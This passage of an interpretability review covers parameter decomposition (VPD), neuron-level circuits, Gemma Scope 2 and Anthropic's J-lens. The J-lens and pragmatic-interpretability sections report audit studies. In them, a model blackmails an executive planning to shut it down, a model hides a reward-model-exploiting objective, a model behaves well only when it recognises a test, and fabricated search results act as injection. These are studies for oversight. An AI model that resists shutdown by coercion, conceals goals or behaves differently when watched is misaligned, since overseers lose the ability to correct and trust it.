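| transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained in. With 16 active latents, for example, transcoders trained on original activations reach 0.23, compared with VPD's 0.42.

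Under other conditions, the same transcoders do much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with errors from earlier transcoders learn to correct one another's mistakes instead of imitating the layers, which is a clear failure of mechanistic faithfulness. VPD's stability is less surprising because its training removes parts of random sets of matrices, which creates conditions like those in all three tests. A transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions would be a fairer comparison.

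### The same number of pieces, but different pieces

VPD should also avoid the splitting that affects SAEs and transcoders, because extra narrow pieces would distort the output whenever the masks left them on. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many available subcomponents as in the main run. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, counting those active at least once in a million tokens, and sparsity and accuracy barely changed. By contrast, the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

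This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split mechanisms just because it has spare capacity. A second test is less convincing. It counted two latents or two subcomponents as a match if the cosine between the directions they write in was above 0.5. In this test, 57% of the latents in a transcoder with about 4,000 per layer had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, but few subcomponents match across VPD runs at all, which limits how many can have more than one match.

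Repeating VPD from different random starting points shows how much the pieces vary. Bushnaq and colleagues took each part in one run, found the most similar part in another, and averaged the cosines:

| What they compared | average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| per-layer transcoders trained on output | 0.44 |
| cross-layer transcoders trained on output | 0.35 |
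| per-layer transcoders trained on each layer | 0.81 |
| cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer | 0.61 |

Untrained VPD directions score about 0.13, so training brings the runs closer together. The average drops to 0.28 for whole subcomponents, partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their read directions and between their write directions. Even so, the usual transcoder is much more consistent across runs than VPD.

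Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness is more important than agreement between runs. If they are right, that weakens any claim that the 9,972 live subcomponents are the definitive mechanisms of this network. VPD's subcomponents are not unique by the test that Leask and colleagues applied to SAE latents.

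The subcomponents seem about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several examples on which a subcomponent or latent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer, and better than those trained on output, but only after they ignored importances below 0.1. This cut-off is defensible because dropping those weak uses raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

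### Attention shared between heads

VPD's most useful result may be on attention, which transcoder graphs left largely unexplained. Explaining attention through pairs of latents can take about 10,000 terms for one head and two positions. VPD splits the query matrix, which reads the current position, and the key matrix, which reads the positions a head might attend to, into subcomponents. In the second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, giving only 720 possible pairs. Each subcomponent can also span all six heads, which helps when several heads perform one function together.

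One such job is attending to the previous token. A head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention there, and several others also favour recent tokens. A study of single heads would probably have named that head the previous-token head without examining the others.

Bushnaq and colleagues instead found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that matter at almost every position (96.7% and 99.8% of tokens). Their contribution to a head's attention score is

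a × b × c(d)

where a is the query subcomponent's reading at the current position, b is the key subcomponent's reading at the other position, and c depends only on the weights and the distance d between the two. The distance matters because this model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For this pair, c is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, in several heads at once.

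Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Shi and colleagues require this kind of intervention for stronger claims, but it doesn't show what the model does with the information from those tokens.

It is less clear why several heads do the same job. Each head can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the heads seemed to read mostly different parts of it, so together they could carry more information about the previous token than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

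Another query subcomponent in the same layer shows why VPD can't rely on a subcomponent's own reading alone. It has a strong reading on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only when they follow "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". Two key subcomponents respond to those earlier words, and without their response the strong reading has little effect. The mechanism is crude and sometimes makes "is" attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. An explanation that includes such mistakes is more believable than one in which every part follows grammar perfectly.

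### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs of subcomponents to follow a prediction through all four layers. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They learned new importances for this one prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as they could while testing the rest with random and adversarial masks. The resulting graph has 150 subcomponents.

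Its strongest connections form two paths. In the first, subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the fourth layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". The second path detects the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. Removing the subcomponent that writes the gender information at "lost" changed the model's top prediction to "his".

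One subcomponent on the gender path is active on female names and writing about women, but also on other kinds of text, especially scientific writing. The decomposition therefore still has polysemantic units, despite the penalty meant to separate unrelated functions.

When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the selection without random or adversarial masks, they needed only six subcomponents, almost exactly the strongest ones on the two paths. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the original model's. The six also gave "her" for "The lady lost". However, adversarial masks on the other subcomponents reduced the probability to less than 0.0005.

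The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they don't include the ones that suppress other predictions in the full network. The larger graph does much better but is also incomplete. It gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything outside the graph is removed and 0.443 under adversarial masks.

On another prompt, "< u , v", the original model predicts the closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents that write the second layer's attention output at "v" cuts this to 0.015. In the graph for this prompt, the same removal leaves the probability at about 1.000 when the importances are used as masks, but cuts it to 0.021 under adversarial masks. The adversarial version therefore predicts the removal's effect on the original model far better.

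Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much earlier work that looked for small circuits by masking out everything else. Their examples support this view but don't show how common the problem is. Avoiding it required a graph of 150 parts for one word, and they don't try to explain the whole graph.

The connections in these graphs are also rougher than the linear ones in transcoder graphs. Each is an estimate of how sensitive one subcomponent is to a small change in another, measured through the model's real neurons and attention. Like the attributions in APD, these estimates can therefore miss an influence that would appear if a subcomponent were removed completely. The graph also can't be run by itself to compute the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have traced how information flows but have not yet explained the computation.

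### Changing an emoticon by hand

If subcomponents are parts of the model, a researcher should be able to change one and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face by following an opening ":" or "=" with "o". They couldn't simply link those characters to "o", because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

Six subcomponents in the third layer respond to the first character of an emoticon but very little to the same character elsewhere. The researchers edited one of them by replacing its write direction with the one that raises the probability of "o", leaving its read direction unchanged. The edit needed no training and worked as intended, with some side effects on other text.

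For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, using examples of where to predict "o" and penalising other changes. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side less than the manual edit did, but disturbed general text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

The manual edit is therefore most attractive when labelled examples are scarce. But the test depended on VPD throughout. Bushnaq and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it raised the probability of "o" where the chosen subcomponent was active, and they used the same subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples. The test therefore can't show whether the subcomponent misses some emoticons. They also acknowledge that they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons. However, this was the first way of editing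 they tried, and they expect others to work better.

### How much damage a decomposition should survive

VPD's main weakness is in the property it was designed to improve. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far adversarial masks could push the model's predictions from the original, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence depends heavily on how long the search for damaging masks runs:

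| Steps of the search | divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score roughly 8. After 160 steps, the masks have made the model much worse than a uniform guess, even though they changed only what VPD classifies as wholly or partly unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust to 160 steps or more".

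They argue, however, that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. In the example of 100 subcomponents that each add or subtract 0.1, the small changes might be ordinary interference from mechanisms the network isn't using on this input. It would then be reasonable to call those mechanisms unneeded, but a search could still keep the positive changes and remove the negative ones. A method that had to be robust to every such combination would treat nearly everything as needed.

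They suggest that a decomposition should hold up under the removals researchers are likely to make on the texts they care about. For example, someone who removes the subcomponents for biology wants the model to behave as before on other subjects, and is very unlikely to remove the worst combination of subcomponents by accident.

This is a good reason not to expect a divergence of zero, but it doesn't fully explain one of 40. Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same values of r on all 128 texts in the batch to stop it from exploiting noise in individual texts, so damage this large probably reflects some systematic faults as well. They say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that it could be made much more robust.

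Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build an account of the whole model from explanations of single predictions, so those explanations need to combine. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the pronoun predicted after "princess lost" and another explains a closing bracket. A network that keeps both sets should still make both predictions. If the bracket subcomponents disturb the pronoun prediction, the two explanations don't combine. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether VPD is robust enough for explanations to combine. One of their proposals is to aim the search at combinations of subcomponents that matter on other texts, which would be a more direct test of this than running the present search for longer.

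### Cost and independent evidence

A model with 67 million weights is tiny by current standards, but VPD still needs a lot of computation to decompose it. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens. A rough count of weights and tokens suggests that training the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. That estimate excludes the repeated runs with different masks. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance network, and possibly a longer search for damaging masks. They suggest that decomposing a model for only one kind of text could reduce the computation.

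Larger models would also need new tuning. The method has five loss terms, and the penalty on importance and two learning rates usually need the most adjustment. Reconstruction collapses if the penalty is too strong, and too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too weak.

VPD also has an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components, a step SPD had left open. It merges subcomponents that tend to matter at the same position when this shortens the description. It therefore can't group a mechanism's parts if they always act at different positions, as the query and key subcomponents of an attention mechanism may. Bushnaq and colleagues had not carefully tuned the procedure. They rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually clear enough, so in practice the unit of description is still a rank-one piece of one matrix.

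The team that developed VPD produced all these results. It also trained the transcoders, chose the case studies and changed the method many times in response to its experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same flat count of live subcomponents in a smaller language model trained on simple stories, but the detailed evidence comes from one decomposition of one model. They have released their code, so other researchers can test whether the method works equally well on models and behaviours the team did not choose.

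## Neurons and activation-based methods in use since 2025

Some researchers turned to the weights, while others returned to neurons or kept working with activations. Part of the evidence against the older units turned out to depend on how researchers had compared them.

Marks and colleagues found that about 100 sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents accounted for most of a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, argue that comparisons like this underrate neurons because earlier work counted the wrong numbers as neurons and chose the important ones with a poor method.

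### Counting the right numbers

Arora and colleagues say that earlier work used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its baseline, instead of the activations of the layer's neurons. In the small transformer described at the start, this would mean studying 768 output coordinates instead of 3,072 neurons. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no particular meaning.

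To compare both choices with SAE latents, they used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and the same benchmark as Marks and colleagues. Each example is a pair such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". For each of four sentence types, the researchers scored every unit's influence on 300 pairs, kept the most influential units and replaced the rest with their average activations. They then tested this circuit on 40 new pairs. Its faithfulness is

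(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9.

The first experiments scored influence with integrated gradients, a standard method. It moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the slope of the output along the way. With this method, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

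Switching to a method called RelP closed the remaining gap. RelP treats each of the network's curves as a straight line that matches the curve's output for the current input. Llama's neurons, for example, use the curve x × σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the curve reaches its lowest value, −0.28, and its slope is zero, so a method that uses only the slope there gives the input no credit. RelP holds σ(x) at its actual value of 0.22 and credits the input with −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the whole output.

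Llama's neurons also multiply two readings of the residual stream, so multiplying each reading by the activation's slope with respect to it counts the activation twice. Suppose the readings are 2 and 3 and the frozen factor is 1, so the activation is 6. The two products are 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, for a total of 12. RelP therefore halves both products, so that the credit again adds up to 6.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, where the same neuron at two positions counts as two units. The comparison favored the SAEs in one respect, because a circuit could include an SAE's reconstruction error as a unit. Neurons also performed nearly as well as SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models.

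RelP may not be better for every purpose. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark for tracing circuits between whole attention heads and MLP layers, and its average error of 0.08 was the same as that of a simpler gradient-based estimate.

### From Dallas to Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example from Lindsey and colleagues' work on attribution graphs, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method returned 257 influential neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 of these whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

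The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. The match is less striking because the researchers hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons and already knew what the earlier graph contained. Some labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un".

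Their interventions are better evidence. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of the "state" group did not change the top answer, but changing those of any of the other five groups did. On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

### What remains of the case against neurons

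The results of Arora and colleagues undercut the claim that an explanation needs many more neurons than latents. Neurons also reproduce the network exactly, so they need no error nodes, and researchers don't have to train a dictionary to find them. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders only with neurons selected by activation and never ran their tracing method on neurons. Arora and colleagues' own benchmark compares neurons with SAEs but not with transcoders.

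The old figure of 1,500 neurons may also be partly due to the model Marks and colleagues studied, which had 70 million weights. Arora and colleagues suspect that newer designs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input, let a model represent more features while keeping activations sparse, but they haven't tested this explanation.

However, a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. The most influential neuron at the last word of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Probably only one of these roles matters for an English test sentence, so the circuit for a narrow task can be small even if its neurons do unrelated things elsewhere. Polysemantic neurons remain a problem for anyone who wants to read the weights as general rules, as they were in 2020.

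The circuits are also hard to read. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections between the 1,000 most influential neurons, their best method needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons automatically, much as transcoder users group latents into supernodes.

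Another way to keep neurons as the unit of analysis is to train networks whose neurons are easier to understand, as Elhage and colleagues had tried with softmax linear units in 2022. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. When the researchers pruned a model to the part needed for a simple task, they often found neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. Making the weights sparser reduced what the models could do, so this approach can't yet explain the neurons of an ordinary model without some loss of capability.

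### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs in March 2025 but kept training them. In December, the team published a second, larger collection of dictionaries, according to the release's demonstration page (Neuronpedia, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) explain that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviours.

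Gemma Scope 2 covers ten models in the Gemma 3 family, with 270 million to 27 billion weights. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer of every model has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, as well as transcoders. At four depths in each model, researchers can choose from a wider range of sizes, up to about a million latents. Cross-layer transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train, are available only for the two smallest model sizes.

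To address some of the known faults, the team also used a version of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption and penalized latents that are active too often. Most of the transcoders come in a version with an extra linear map from the layer's input to its output, which the team found strictly beneficial. With this map, the latents should only have to reproduce what a linear map can't. But no latent describes what passes through the map, so better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the latents explain more.

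Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs for finding latents connected with a behaviour and the transcoders for tracing circuits. The announcement shows that researchers wanted these tools, including for larger models. It gives examples of latents but doesn't compare them with probes or prompting, so it is no reason to revise the results of the 2025 comparisons.

### Finding what nobody has named

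Researchers can still want SAEs despite those comparisons because the comparisons barely tested discovery, the search for properties that nobody has thought to label. Arora and colleagues, who are sceptical of SAEs, accept that supervised methods often outperform them but list two exploratory uses for SAEs, comparing datasets and comparing models.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model and wants to know what changed besides the behavior it was training for. It has no obvious property to label, so it can't simply train a probe. It could run the same texts through both versions and look for the SAE latents whose activations differ most. Gemma Scope 2 is convenient for this because each SAE trained on a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version.

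This argument gives SAEs a plausible role, but it doesn't show that they fill it better than other tools. A fair test would be to hide a property in a model or dataset, then compare how often and how quickly people find it with an SAE and with simpler tools. Such a test is worth running because Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose the same dataset errors. SAEs also have a newer competitor that needs no labels or dictionary training.

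### Directions defined by the words they lead to

Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026, along with a short summary, *A global workspace in language models*. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which assigns every token in the model's vocabulary one direction at each layer. On average, a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

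To find these directions, the researchers measure how much a slight change in the residual stream at an earlier layer changes the final residual stream, at the same position and at later ones. They average the resulting matrix over 1,000 prompts, because the matrix from a single prompt also reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt. If J is the averaged matrix and u is the row vector that the model uses to score a token at the end, the token's direction at the earlier layer is uJ.

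A simpler method, the logit lens, applies u directly to the earlier layer. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, u is (1, 0) for "Paris", and the later layers on average swap the two coordinates. The J-lens direction for "Paris" is then (0, 1). If the activations at the earlier layer are (0.2, 3), the reading for "Paris" is 3 with the J-lens and 0.2 with the logit lens.

An SAE learns directions that help to rebuild activations, whereas the J-lens defines directions by their effect on the output. Each J-lens direction is also already labeled, because it belongs to a token. But typically only about 25 are meaningfully active at once, and together they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

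### A small part with a large effect

The researchers tested whether this small part matters more than the rest. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a concept vector for each item from the model's average response to a request to talk about it, compared with its response to other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They swapped one part of an item's vector for the same part of another item's, scaling all changes to the same size, and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

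The J-lens part's better result here is unsurprising, since the researchers had defined the directions by their effect on the model's words. A harder test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, although the model never names either animal. For 90 such questions, the researchers built a vector for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it the same way. The J-lens part held about 10 to 15% of the variance.

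| What the researchers swapped | new item among top five answers | answer to two-step question changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| remainder of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| remainder, with J-lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder has most of its effect by changing the J-lens readings in later layers. But holding those readings fixed also keeps the original concept active, which could account for some of the drop. The two-step results are still good evidence that a direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. Braun and colleagues had found the reverse case, a high-variance direction that barely affected the output.

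The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number.

The swaps are unreliable across tasks. In another experiment, the researchers made the same swap in prompts about different properties of a country, month, animal or number, such as France's capital, language and continent. They got the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model's representation of small numbers doesn't line up with the directions for the corresponding tokens.

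### Processing that the J-lens misses

Much of what a model does doesn't depend on these directions. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, it named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one. When asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the same swap. The model can also break lines of text at roughly the right width without any number appearing in the J-lens readings, though numbers appear if someone asks how long the lines are.

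The researchers interpret this finding through global workspace theory, which holds that the brain broadcasts a small selection of its contents for use in reasoning and speech while most processing runs separately. In practice, the finding means that the J-lens can't provide a complete list of a network's parts. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

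SAE latents remain useful for describing what the J-lens directions don't capture. Only a small fraction of SAE latents aligned with those directions, and the others mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping. In some layers, the best-aligned latents had a stronger effect on the next MLP layer than the J-lens directions did. The researchers suspect that these latents are closer to the directions the model uses because they don't have to correspond to a single token.

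### Reading a model during an audit

The J-lens can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them without giving a reason. The J-lens readings on those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

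In a second case, the researchers tested whether such readings affect behaviour. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one reason it had not attempted blackmail, though it still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds.

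The researchers compared the J-lens with the logit lens on models with a known hidden objective. One model had learned to write answers that the reward models used in training would score highly, and to conceal that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 J-lens readings even on unrelated questions, but never in those of a model without the objective. The logit lens found neither word in the model with the objective. The J-lens therefore has an advantage over the simpler method, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know them would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

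Anthropic published the study itself, and outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments because they use Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are not public. Researchers can still try the method on other models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts the company invited, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired much of the work.

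## Whether the changes of unit were progress or drift

By 2026 researchers were working with all of these units, and none had replaced the others. What researchers did after each finding was less orderly than it seems when the units are listed by date, as a chain of refutations in which each failure led to the next idea.

| Unit | Finding against it | Kind of negative result | What researchers did next |
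|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | many respond to unrelated things | counterexamples in trained networks | trained networks to have clearer neurons (2022), then sparse autoencoders (2023) |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents | they split, go silent on some cases and differ between runs | proofs about small constructed cases, and counterexamples | changed how SAEs are trained; some turned to the weights (January 2025) |
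| SAE latents | linear probes detected concepts better, and prompting steered better | lost comparisons | Google DeepMind deprioritised fundamental SAE research (March 2025) |
| Transcoder latents | graphs leave attention unexplained, and a transcoder can match a layer's output by a different route | counterexamples | added attributions for attention; tried a penalty on mismatched Jacobians |
| Components that span all the weights | training worked only with heavy tuning, even on toy networks | counterexamples in toy networks | switched to rank-one subcomponents and random masks (June 2025) |
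| Rank-one subcomponents | carefully chosen removals ruin the model's predictions | counterexample in a language model | trained against such removals (May 2026), without making the subcomponents fully robust |

Only the first row ends with much of the field adopting a new unit. The most public negative result, in which simple probes performed better, led to no new unit.

### What the dates allow

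The move away from neurons is the best example of a finding causing a change, although the effect was slow. Nguyen and colleagues identified polysemantic neurons in deep artificial networks in 2016, and were the first to do so as far as Sharkey knows (*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, 2025). Neuroscientists had observed similar cells in brains perhaps as early as 1998, and sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs, dates from 1996. Yet researchers were still publishing detailed studies of curve-detecting neurons in 2020, and they took up dictionary learning to deal with polysemantic neurons only in 2022 and 2023.

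So researchers had both the counterexample and the remedy for years without connecting them. They probably lacked an explanation, which the superposition hypothesis supplied once Elhage and colleagues made it concrete with toy models in 2022.

Transcoders don't fit the chain of negative results. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connections that don't change with the input, which SAEs on either side of an MLP layer can't provide. They would have needed a different tool for circuits even if every SAE latent had matched a feature perfectly.

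Negative results explain about half of the move to parameter decomposition. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Lee Sharkey said that the first parameter decomposition paper joined two lines of thought. He had noticed conceptual and practical problems while working on SAEs, while Lucius Bushnaq was looking for a foundation for decomposing networks, a search that didn't depend on SAEs going wrong. Sharkey gave this account months after the paper came out in January, but the paper lists the same faults in SAEs, so he can't have made up the motive later.

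Google DeepMind's case is the most complicated. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, had been growing more pessimistic about ambitious work since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. In August 2024 his colleague Lewis Smith published his doubts about one of the assumptions behind the search for features in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (lsgos, 2024), and stressed that they were his own and not the team's. By March 2025 Smith and colleagues were writing as a team that it was unclear whether a network has a set of "true concepts" to find.

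The doubts therefore came before the experiment on harmful prompts. The experiment still mattered, because the team later wrote that without such tests it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence. But the new directions that Smith and colleagues listed were comparing models with one another, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering, none of which is a new way to split a network into parts.

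Researchers who knew the same evidence drew different conclusions from it, which is another reason to doubt that the findings determined the changes of unit. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues published their review of open problems, to which Smith and colleagues refer readers for a list of faults in SAEs. Its co-authors didn't have to agree on every line, but they knew the same evidence, and six of them responded to it in three ways. By the end of that year, Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research had worked on splitting weights, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had published attribution graphs built on transcoders, and Arthur Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind had given up on complete reverse engineering.

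Negative results did drive changes within parameter decomposition. The first method needed constant tuning, so its developers replaced it within five months. The second failed under carefully chosen removals, so they trained the third to withstand them. Each of these changes addressed a specific fault, but a change of unit also depends on what a team wants from an explanation, and teams disagree about that.

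### Sharkey's argument from anomalies

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they have not yet agreed on basic concepts, methods and standards. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change. In it, researchers work within a shared paradigm until they collect too many anomalies, which are results the paradigm can't explain. This leads to a crisis and eventually to a new paradigm.

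Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and early research on neural networks. It includes the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that switching off a part shows what it does. He divides work within this paradigm into two "waves", one about neurons from roughly 2012 to 2021 and one about dictionaries from 2022. He thinks the second wave entered a crisis in 2025, and calls Google DeepMind's result on harmful prompts the last straw.

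Some of Sharkey's anomalies are conceptual, and training a better dictionary would not remove them. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature. They can't say in general where a feature with several dimensions, such as a circle of months, begins and ends, or why features are arranged as they are. They have partial fixes for representations that span several layers or attention heads, but Sharkey considers these fixes incompatible with one another.

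His proposed solution is to define mechanisms first, as components of the weights that meet the requirements of parameter decomposition. A feature is then a property of the input that activates a mechanism. On this view, the months form a circle because of how later mechanisms use them. He also expects parameter decomposition to avoid the splitting seen in SAEs, because its components must add up to a fixed set of weights.

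Sharkey helped invent parameter decomposition, the method he recommends, and it predates the crisis it is supposed to resolve. But he says that it resolves the anomalies only in theory and doesn't yet amount to a third wave.

Adam Shai, a researcher who commented on the post, wasn't persuaded that the change was so deep. For fun, he rewrote parts of Sharkey's argument as a case for a new paradigm called "Activation Decomposition", which is roughly what the field was already doing, and asked why decomposing parameters should be fundamentally different. Filan had similarly told Sharkey that the method looked almost like a sparse autoencoder for the network. Sharkey accepted much of this. Both methods try to describe a network with as few objects as possible, and he replied to Shai that a method designed to fix the second wave's problems will naturally resemble it.

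Another reader asked what happens if researchers extract many components that they can explain and are left with one large component that they can't. That component would in effect be an error node. In the decomposition of a small language model published a year later, all the subcomponents together reproduce the model almost exactly, but removing those that the method considers unneeded makes the predictions noticeably worse. So there is still a remainder, but it is spread over thousands of subcomponents instead of concentrated in one.

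Daniel Tan's *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (July 2024) uses the same philosopher as Sharkey's history but gives a rival account. It argues that researchers may not have good enough concepts to understand what they are seeing. Tan imagines someone who finds that an unknown quantity rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and who concludes that it "must be polysemantic". A physicist would recognise it as entropy, a single quantity. Some neurons that researchers call polysemantic could likewise respond to a single concept. For example, after a neuron that picks out baseball players also fired on "goal", a reader of *Fact Finding* suggested a connection between the two.

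The two accounts differ less than their titles suggest. Sharkey also thinks the inherited paradigm may be a poor one, because decades of applying the same ideas to brains have produced limited progress. When Shai asked how the label affects what researchers should do, Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure it made much difference.

### Judging methods by what they are good for

Around the start of December 2025, Nanda's team went further than it had in March. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team has stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and asks others to consider stopping too. The team now starts from a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe, picks a task on today's models that stands in for that goal, and tries the simplest methods first. In its view, researchers should develop a new method only when simple ones such as prompting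 and probes have failed.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thinks it made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress as the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error would make possible. The team found similar strengths and weaknesses in transcoders, so it thinks the lesson probably applies to them too.

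Its main example is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given at the same time, also presents this experiment as the example for useful work to follow.

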